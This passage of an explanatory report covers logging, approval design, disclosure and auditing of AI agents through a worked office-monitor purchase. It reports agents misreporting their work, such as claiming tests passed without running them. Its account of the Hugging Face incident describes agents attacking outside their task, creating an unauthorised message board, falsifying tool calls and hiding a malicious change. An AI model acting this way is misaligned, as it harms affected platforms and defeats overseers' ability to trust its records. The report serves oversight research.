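Access tiers let the company keep all its evidence, so they are the best measure while an investigation is likely. Chan and colleagues suggest that an outside adjudicator could approve requests for records that identify people. That would protect the employee better than a rule that the company's management could waive.

Key deletion lets a company keep a tamper-evident log and still make personal data unreadable. The software encrypts the message before adding it to the chain and computes the hash from the encrypted text. When the company deletes the key, the entry stays in place and the hashes still match. The method works only if the company deletes every copy of the key, including those in backups. If one key covered everything the manager did, erasing their data from one run would make their approvals unreadable in every other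 run. Using a separate key for each person in each run avoids this, but gives the company many keys to protect.

For the monitor purchase, I would combine all three methods. The software should redact passwords and replace names with codes from the start. Access tiers should protect the full text until the auditors have finished with the year's accounts. The company should then delete the keys to the messages but keep the order, the price and the approval. An investigator in 2030 could still reconstruct the purchase, but not the conversation with B.

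### Who holds the logs

The logs of a vendor that runs agents for thousands of companies, or of a personal assistant used by millions of people, give whoever holds them more power than a single company's purchasing records would. These logs reveal more about people as agents take over more of their activities. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than humans, because all of an agent's activity passes through the firm that runs it. That firm, or a government that can compel it to hand over data, could use the logs for surveillance. The ICO also lists the concentration of personal information in assistant agents among the new risks.

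One response is a data trust, in which users or their accountable representatives, rather than the firm, decide how others may use the logs. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts only as a possibility and do not work out who would pay for one or how quickly it could respond after an incident.

AEPD suggests splitting the logs by task. If one model serves purchasing, recruitment and customer service, a log kept at the model would bring together everything that employees, applicants and customers have entered. AEPD advises that the shared model should record little more than the source and type of each request. Each department then keeps the content of its own runs under its own rules. Purchasing could keep its traces for two years and recruitment for less time, and someone who broke into one department's logs would not get the others.

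Hash trees let an outsider verify a record without storing it. Each company could keep its own traces and send only a daily root hash to a witness. The witness would learn nothing about the monitors but could later confirm that the company had not altered the order of its traces.

Scattered logs are harder to investigate because each holder may delete its part of the trace on a different date. The company can lower this risk by agreeing with its vendors on a common run number and retention period. Decentralised storage also does little to stop people who want to avoid being logged. Chan and colleagues point out that someone can run a downloaded agent on their own hardware, where no vendor logs it. The services the agent contacts may then hold the only independent evidence of what it did.

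## Informing users, approvers and the public

A well-protected trace of the monitor purchase does not help a manager who has only a minute to approve the order. Somebody has to turn the trace into a request the manager can act on. Shortening the trace is not enough, because the original summary was already short.

### Rewriting the approval request

The manager approved a request that accurately listed "supplier B, 40 monitors, €7,560". If B lets customers cancel free of charge until the goods ship, a more useful request would include that term and link to the quote and the register entry.

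For example, an agent might ask an approver whether to order 40 monitors from supplier B. The request gives the cost as €9,072, which is €7,560 plus 20% tax, based on B's quote of €189 a monitor before tax. It also states that B's approval ended on 30 September, according to the supplier register. The employee set a limit of "under €8,000", and the request notes that the agent hasn't confirmed whether this includes tax. If it does, the order is €1,072 over. Cancelling is free until B ships the monitors, but the agent has already emailed B about the order, and nobody can recall that email. The approver can approve the order, reject it, or ask the employee about tax.

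| | Original summary | Rewritten request | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One line | About 90 words | About 60 entries |
| Cost with tax | Missing | €9,072 | Missing unless the reader works it out |
| B's approval | Missing | Ended on 30 September | Only the old note that calls B approved |
| Tax assumption | Missing | Marked as unconfirmed | The reader has to infer it |
| Cancelling | Missing | Free until shipping | Only if the agent read B's terms |
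| Earlier steps | Missing | The email to B | All of them |

The full log is of limited help. The agent never opened the supplier register, so the log contains the outdated note but not the register entry that invalidates it. A manager could read all 60 log entries and still approve the order in good faith. The rewritten request is better mainly because it adds a register lookup and a tax calculation, both from outside the run.

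Software should fill in most of these lines, because an agent's own account leaves out much of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Claims that match no logged action are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed after it searched the test files but ran no tests. Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan. A purchasing agent that planned to check the register but relied on its memory instead might therefore still report the check.

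The request offers a third choice because the manager doesn't know what the employee meant by €8,000. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that some people who tried a web-browsing agent also wanted a way to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting.

The request leaves out the model's reasoning text. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews in which several software practitioners said they skip or give up on an agent's reasoning because there is too much to read.

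### When to ask, and signs of careless approval

Singapore's IMDA recommends short, clear requests and suggests adding useful information such as a confidence score. Such a score could mislead the manager in the monitor purchase, because the agent could report near certainty that 40 × 189 is below 8,000 and still be wrong about the tax.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that need approval include both making payments and sending communications. By that standard, the email to B needed approval too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of it together. The manager would then see the draft email and the order in one request, before either was sent.

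In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, puts its requests in context by explaining complex commands in plain language. Before a database backup, for example, it tells the user where the copy will go and that the original will stay unchanged.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Poor prompts also discourage people from reading later ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

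IMDA's two warning signs of careless approval are few rejections and very fast responses. Few rejections are hard to interpret, because a good agent also gives a manager little to reject. Suppose 2% of an agent's orders have a fault, and a careful manager catches three quarters of these and rejects nothing else. That manager rejects 1.5% of orders and has about a 22% chance of rejecting none in a run of 100, which is the same record as a careless manager who approves everything. The company can learn more by occasionally inserting a test order with a known fault.

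Some experimental evidence supports using response time as a sign of how much people check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in checking time.

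Asking managers whether they are sure would not help much, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

Vigilance also seems to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, but if it holds more widely, a manager who sees one bad order will not stay alert for long.

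### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of a request like the one above. It examines actions that look harmless alone but break the user's instructions because of earlier steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

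Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those inputs, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
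| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface quoted the user's instructions and described the combined effect in one sentence, for example, "The attachment came from raw invoice rows." That sentence linked to the supporting log entries, and the reviewer decided whether the effect was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes no effect (from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either of these interfaces. The participants were unpaid volunteers. Half the requests they reviewed were bad, and a manager who sees one bad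 order in 50 will probably be less alert.

A company should compare response times only within one kind of request because, as the table shows, reviewers were faster with the fourth interface than with the full log, and they did not make more mistakes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less encouraging results with a display closer to a list of assumptions. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used an agent's ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

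The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished run. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

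The third study built the list of requirements and assumptions into the trace and compared this version with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48). People who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so about 41 seconds faster, though with so few participants this could be chance. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new version, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the ordinary trace.

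Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements were misleading. The display relied on the agent's own account, so it also checked off requirements that the agent mistakenly reported as met. The monitor request should therefore show "approved supplier" as met only if the register confirms it.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that 20 people understood coding agents' runs and located errors more accurately and faster with a visual trace than with the ordinary logs. The participants' task resembled an auditor's work more than a manager's, because they were answering questions about a trace, while a manager first has to suspect that something is wrong.

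People may approve things they never asked for even when the request is clearly described. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the requests for these seven. They allowed a $25 airport lounge pass 32% of the time and $12 travel insurance 35% of the time, although the prompts stated the amounts. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since someone may be glad to be offered insurance.

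Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private data. This cut the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. For 114 of the 140 rules, people chose "ask me" instead of "allow" or "never", and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may differ in other ways. Still, sending managers fewer requests evidently does not guarantee that they will review the rest more carefully.

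A rule protects the company better when software enforces it automatically. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where each file's content came from and blocks any action that breaks the user's instructions or that it cannot assess. For one agent, this reduced unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack, with no human involved, while completed legitimate runs fell only from 104 to 100. The software needs a good record. When part of it was missing, the software detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and legitimate completions fell to 77%.

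If the order system blocks suppliers whose approval has lapsed and the employee settles the tax question, the manager only has to decide whether the monitors are worth €9,072. That decision is part of a manager's job and doesn't require finding an agent's mistakes.

### What users and outsiders should learn

Employees need different information from managers. IMDA recommends that companies tell users about the agent's powers, their own responsibilities, and whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. Workday, a business software company, also gives its staff factsheets listing what its agents cannot do. For example, its recruitment agent cannot make hiring decisions.

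After the purchase, a short message to the employee could give the order number, the total with tax, the name of someone who can still cancel the order, and the sentence "You confirmed that the limit excludes tax". An employee who never confirmed this could then report the error while it is still easy to fix.

B's sales representative should be told that an AI agent is writing, which EU law now requires, and should also get the name of a human contact. Anyone less directly involved, such as a losing supplier or a company considering the same agent, has to rely on what the developer publishes.

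### What developers publish about their agents

The most systematic survey of that material is the 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, which the University of Cambridge announced on 20 February 2026 in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The researchers selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue goals over several steps, change things in other systems and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming. In addition, either the agent had to attract wide public interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or have joined one of several industry groups or safety agreements.

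The final list had 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. An agent that only buys office equipment would be too specialised to qualify, but the platform a company used to build it might be listed among the business workflow platforms.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. Each researcher covered certain fields for all the agents, which kept the coding consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 23% of developers responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

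Eight fields concerned safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%) across 30 agents. Business platforms had the largest share of gaps, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The total may overstate the lack of disclosure, because an empty entry for known incidents may mean that there were none. But 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

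The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Twenty-one agents had no documented default of disclosing that they are AI, partly because business platforms generally leave that disclosure to their customers. A company that builds a purchasing agent on one of these platforms may have to add the notice itself.

All these counts describe 31 December 2025, so they are not current. The disclosure figure is probably the most out of date, because the EU duty to identify AI systems began seven months later. The number of agent system cards may also have grown. Developers have continued to publish about their models, but a document such as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers a model that many agents can use, not a specific agent. The number of empty fields rose from 198 of 1,350 in the university's announcement to 227 in the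 conference paper. Both figures refer to the same date, so the increase does not show that developers became more secretive.

### Why a model's report does not cover the agent

Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agents built on it. Information about the model alone cannot fully explain an agent's behaviour, which also depends on its instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

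A report on the purchasing agent's model might show that the model is good at arithmetic and usually resists malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's quote. This is useful information, but readers would not learn from it that the agent's memory keeps supplier approvals after they expire, that the order form has no field for tax, or that a sub-agent can email suppliers before anyone approves the order. A second company could use the same model with a current supplier register and a required tax field, and its agent would avoid the first two problems.

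A system card for the purchasing agent would therefore have to describe the agent as the company runs it:

- The model and its version, the tools, and what the agent may do with each.
- Where its memory comes from and when entries expire.
- Which actions need approval, and which it can take first.
- Tests of the whole agent, including a supplier whose approval has lapsed and a budget that doesn't mention tax.
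- Known failures, and whom to contact about new ones.

The platform's vendor could not write all of this. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's agents as joint products of the platform and the business that sets them up, and say that neither side can see everything the other contributes. The vendor should publish what it built and tested, and the business should add its own configuration and results.

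Reports on models are still useful. Almost all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a serious flaw in one model could affect many agents. Evaluators can look for such flaws in a few models more thoroughly than they could in every agent.

### Unpublished safety work

The Index measures what developers publish, so a low score doesn't show that an agent is unsafe. A developer with few public documents may still have tested its agent carefully. Staufer and colleagues allow for this by recording "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. The Index may also miss evidence because they relied on documents in English and Mandarin, and because business vendors may show test results to customers in confidence.

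The 135 empty entries do not necessarily mean that 135 safeguards are missing, but people outside a company cannot rely on tests they don't know about. The gaps are also uneven. The developers of nine agents published results on capability benchmarks, often without comparable information about safety, so they can publish test results when they want to.

Developers have some plausible reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of an agent's defences could help an attacker get around them, and competitors could copy a published design. Test results can also go out of date when the developer changes the model or a tool. Developers may also fear that customers will treat a test of the standard setup as a guarantee for their own.

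These reasons justify withholding details, but rarely justify disclosing nothing. A developer can state who tested the agent, when they tested it, which version and risks the tests covered, and the overall result, without explaining how to defeat a filter. HubSpot names the firm that did its security testing but gives no method or results, so readers cannot tell what the firm examined. Dates and version numbers would address most of the concern about outdated results.

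Buyers can ask in confidence for information that vendors don't publish. IMDA advises companies to request disclosures about a third-party agent's capabilities and data handling, and to check for technical features such as logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide those features, the company can choose another product or give the agent less to do. For example, it might let the agent collect and compare quotes for monitors but have a person place the order.

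## Testing whether a record can answer questions

A vendor's promise to log every tool call is of little use if the logs can't be used to settle a dispute. An auditor can test this in advance by taking one run, listing the questions a dispute about it would raise, and trying to answer each one from the record. Every answer should cite the entry that supports it. If no entry does, the auditor can answer "unknown", which is more useful than a confident mistake.

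### Five questions about the monitor purchase

| Question | Answer | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The email agent wrote to B at 14:24:15, the manager approved the order at 14:31:40, and the purchasing agent placed it at 14:32:07 | Log entries from both agents, with the same run number |
| On whose authority? | The employee asked for monitors and the manager approved the order, but nobody approved the email | The approval entry and the email agent's delegation |
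| On what evidence? | B's quote supports the price, but the note about B's approval was out of date | The text of the quote and the note, and the supplier register for 12 November |
| What caused the choice of B? | Perhaps the note, perhaps the price | Reruns with and without the note |
| What is missing? | Any sign that the agent checked the register or asked about tax | A list of what the record of a purchase should contain |

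An auditor can establish what happened and who authorised it from a complete log alone. To judge the evidence, the auditor also needs the supplier register, which the agent never opened. Omissions are the hardest to find because the log has no entry for anything the agent did not check. The auditor can find them only by comparing the record with a list drawn up beforehand, such as the fields the company requires for every purchase.

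The Australian Government's addendum on agents makes some of this testing mandatory for its agencies. They must assess whether people can trace an agent's decisions, and check that the agent passes accurate inputs to its tools and retrieves information from memory accurately. The purchasing agent would pass the checks on inputs and memory because it entered B's price correctly and retrieved the note word for word. But an auditor who asked what evidence there was for B's approval would still find the problem.

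### Comparing the log with other people's records

The audit should first check whether the log is complete, because the later tests rely on it. The company can ask B for a list of the orders it received in November and compare that list with the log. If an order is in the log but not on B's list, it may never have gone through. An order missing from the log is more worrying, because it means someone or something made an unrecorded purchase in the company's name.

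The company's order system could supply a similar list, but the company controls it and the company's agents can write to it. Bank payments and the mail server's records are also useful. The mail server's records would include the email to B even if the email agent had failed to log it.

Amounts need checking as well as order numbers. B's invoice is for €9,072, but the amount in the log is €7,560. The auditor will quickly recognise the €1,512 difference as value added tax and would naturally ask next whether the employee's €8,000 was meant to cover it. The tax assumption isn't recorded in the log, but a routine comparison with the invoice reveals it after the purchase.

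Two matching records prove little if one is a copy of the other. If the agent had ordered 400 monitors by mistake, B's system would also contain an order for 400, and the error could be found only by checking the employee's request.

### Planting known events

Next, the auditor creates events whose details are known in advance and checks whether the record captures them. For the purchasing agent, these could include:

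- a request to buy from a dummy supplier whose approval has expired
- a budget that doesn't mention tax
- a tool call that fails halfway
- a task that the agent has to pass to a sub-agent.

Each event tests both the agent's behavior and the record, and the auditor should score them separately. An agent that orders from the dummy supplier has failed, but the record is adequate if the log contains the order, the outdated note and the register's expiry date. If the agent refuses the order and the log doesn't show the refusal, the agent has behaved well but the record is inadequate.

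The people who run the logging software shouldn't know which events the auditor planted, and the auditor should keep the list where the agents cannot read it. The dummy supplier must not lead to a real payment. Planted events can only reveal gaps that the auditor thought of, so the company also needs to examine ordinary runs.

### Sampling 300 runs

Suppose the auditor picks 300 of November's runs at random, looks for gaps such as a missing approval or a tool call without its result, and finds none. Gaps are then unlikely to be common in the other runs, though some may still have them.

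If a share p of all runs has a gap, the chance that one randomly chosen run has none is 1 − p, and the chance that 300 have none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The gap rate is therefore probably no more than about 1%. When no gaps are found, a common shortcut for estimating this upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of runs. If the auditor had found one gap, the upper bound would have been about 1.6%.

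At 10,000 runs a day, the company's agents complete 300,000 runs in November, so an upper bound of 1% still allows for almost 3,000 faulty runs. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 3,000 runs. Planted events are usually far fewer than sampled runs. If the log captured all 20 planted events, the upper bound on the share it misses would be 14%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every gap in the runs examined. If the auditor misses one gap in five, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. As with the measure of coverage, the auditor has to draw the sample from a list that comes from outside the log.

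Random sampling also tends to miss gaps concentrated in a few runs. The company had 200 orders above €1,000 in November, or about one for every 1,500 runs, so a sample of 300 would most likely contain none of them. But 200 orders are few enough that the auditor can check them all and randomly sample the other runs.

### Rerunning the purchase without the note

None of these checks can establish whether the note about B changed the agent's choice. To test this, the auditor has to rerun the supplier comparison with and without the note, keeping the quotes, instructions and model the same. If the agent chooses B in 18 of 20 reruns with the note (90%) and 6 of 20 without it (30%), the note raises the chance of choosing B by an estimated 60 percentage points.

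With only 20 runs in each group, the estimate is rough. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two shares gives:

√(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 36 to 84 points. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small samples, gives 30 to 77 points. The auditor can therefore be confident that the note had a substantial effect, but not that the effect was 60 points. If the note had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 4,000 such experiments. With 200 runs in each group and the same shares, the first method would give an interval of 52 to 68 points.

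If the estimates are right, the note probably decided the November purchase, though nobody can be certain about a single run. Out of 100 runs with the note, about 90 would end with B. At most 30 of those would have ended with B without it, so at least 60 of the 90, or two thirds, depended on the note. Whether the note was a good reason to choose B depends on the register, not on this result.

Instead of removing the note, the auditor could replace it with a correct one stating that B's approval ended on 30 September. This would test whether maintaining the memory better would have prevented the order, which is more useful to know if the company is deciding what to fix.

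An item can also matter even when removing it changes nothing. If the memory held two notes calling B approved, the agent might still rely on one after the other was removed, so the auditor would have to remove both to see their effect.

### What limits reruns

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different suppliers, and an auditor can learn very little from a single rerun. In the example, the agent picks B 30% of the time without the note, so an auditor who removed the note and reran the agent once could easily conclude that the note was irrelevant. Reducing the randomness helps, but a hosted model can still give different outputs, because small differences in how the vendor's computers process requests can change a word and everything after it.

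The data that tools return can change too. By December, B may have raised its price and someone may have corrected the register, so a rerun against live systems would test December's conditions. The auditor can avoid this by replaying the stored results from 12 November, which is another reason to keep the full content of tool calls. But stored results cover only the calls the agent made. If the agent opens the supplier register in a rerun without the note, the trace has no result to return, and the auditor needs a dated copy of the register.

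The rerun must not send B another email or order another 40 monitors, so the auditor has to replace those tools with dummies. If the agent can tell it is in a test, it may behave differently. The vendor may also have changed or withdrawn the model. The auditor should at least run both groups over the same period, alternating between them, so that any change in the model affects both.

Because of these problems, reruns are much better for comparing two conditions than for recreating a past event. Reruns are worth the effort for a disputed contract or a rejected job applicant, but not for every order.

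### Finding the faulty step automatically

A long trace can take a person hours to read, so researchers have tested whether models can find the faulty step. An early benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which annotators marked 841 errors. For each error, they recorded its location and type, the evidence for it, a description and the severity of its impact. The types include poor planning, tool misuse, faulty reasoning and violations of instructions.

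Some of TRAIL's traces come from a group of agents that research general questions. Others come from a single agent that fixes software, and these are much longer and contain more tool calls. A model gets full credit only if it finds both where an error occurred and what kind it was. When TRAIL appeared, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 11%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is now only a baseline.

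*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) tests a newer method on the same traces and separately scores how well it identifies an error's location, its type, and both together. Separate scores are useful to an auditor because a tool can save most of the reading by pointing to step 4 of the monitor purchase, even if it mislabels the problem as an arithmetic error. If it reports only "unverified assumption", the auditor has to search the whole trace.

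Even a tool with a perfect score would have no grounds to flag the lapsed approval unless it could also read the supplier register.

Existing benchmarks also test only parts of an auditor's job. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and coded what each one evaluates, such as whether evidence supports a claim, whether a tool call was safe, or where an item in memory came from. They applied a fixed rule to these codes and found that none of the benchmarks evaluates the complete provenance chain. In the monitor example, that chain would run from the order back through the manager's approval, the summary and the choice of B to the quotes, the note and the employee's request.

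Good results on the separate parts do not guarantee a good result overall. If a tool had to reconstruct four links and got each right 90% of the time, it would get all four right in only about 66% of runs, assuming its errors were independent.

The finding applies to 71 works, which Wang and colleagues collected by following citations from 15 papers and standards, including TRAIL. A benchmark that covers the whole chain could exist outside that set. They coded the works themselves, without an independent second coder, but they published how they reached each rating so other researchers can check it.

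### What outsiders established about the Hugging Face break-in

The most demanding public test of agents' records so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been running agents on a cybersecurity test, and many of them worked together to attack the platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found during six days at OpenAI's offices. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

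These records were good enough to answer the basic questions. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR could reconstruct who assigned work to whom and when the agents turned to Hugging Face by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts also show agents losing access on 13 July, which matches the date Hugging Face reported cutting them off.

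The agents' reasoning provided evidence of their motive. They seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in getting its answers, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. The earlier warnings about stated reasoning still apply, but these statements are more convincing than an agent's account of why it picked a supplier, because the agents were describing conduct they knew to be wrong. METR saw little sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning.

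To check how complete the transcripts were, METR sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if METR had found every action, the upper bound on the missing share would be 3%. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so METR estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the board activity.

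The choice of transcripts also affected which questions an investigator could answer. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An investigator can use such a selection to study the attack, but not to estimate how many of the board's users took part. OpenAI later added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set.

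The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A purchasing log with a time in every entry would have spared the investigators this work.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones, and its automatic search missed some cases that the investigators knew about. This weakens the usual ranking of records, in which entries written by the surrounding software are the most reliable, because those entries deserve that trust only while the agent can't interfere with the software. In a post on 6 October, METR argued that companies should treat monitoring tools as critical to security.

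The message board raised similar doubts. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator rights over the system by 19 July and could have edited or deleted messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much. A hash of the board stored with an outside party on 13 July would have shown whether any messages written up to then had later been edited or deleted.

The records were least useful for establishing causes. METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It also could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible security measure, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the agents would still have attacked if an instruction had been changed or a message removed.

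### Relying on AI to read the traces

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and believes it would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

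The analysis was often unreliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

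GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for an independent review of the transcripts, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found no case in which it lied about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have detected one. An auditor of the monitor purchase can lower this risk by using a model from a different developer and checking a random sample of its findings against the original entries. The auditor should also plant a few known faults in the traces and count how many the model finds.

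### The terms of outside access

OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates that METR would examine, and the agreement excluded the question of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigation also left out three topics from a plan for such investigations that METR had published in July: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

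OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30. METR states that nothing else important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about the text.

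OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication, so the two accounts do not confirm each other. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on METR's report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require companies to admit neutral investigators after serious incidents, as it does for transport accidents in the United States. METR was much more positive about OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. But the commenter is right that a company that grants access voluntarily can also decide what to leave out of scope.

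In October 2026, METR set out its general terms for assessing companies. It accepts that a company may redact confidential material, but asks for the right to disclose that the company has done so and whether any finding depends heavily on what was removed. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under these terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check the main conclusions, but METR's table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss shows where the gaps are.

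That kind of assessment relies on access to much more than a set of files. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains the term as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. The first subjects it proposes to assess include how developers monitor their own agents and what those agents are permitted to do.

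OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

A company that buys office equipment won't get this much access to its vendor, and doesn't need it to investigate 40 monitors, but it could still use METR's rule on redactions. If the vendor withholds part of a trace, the contract could let the auditor report that something is missing, which of the five questions it affects, and whether the missing part might change the answer.
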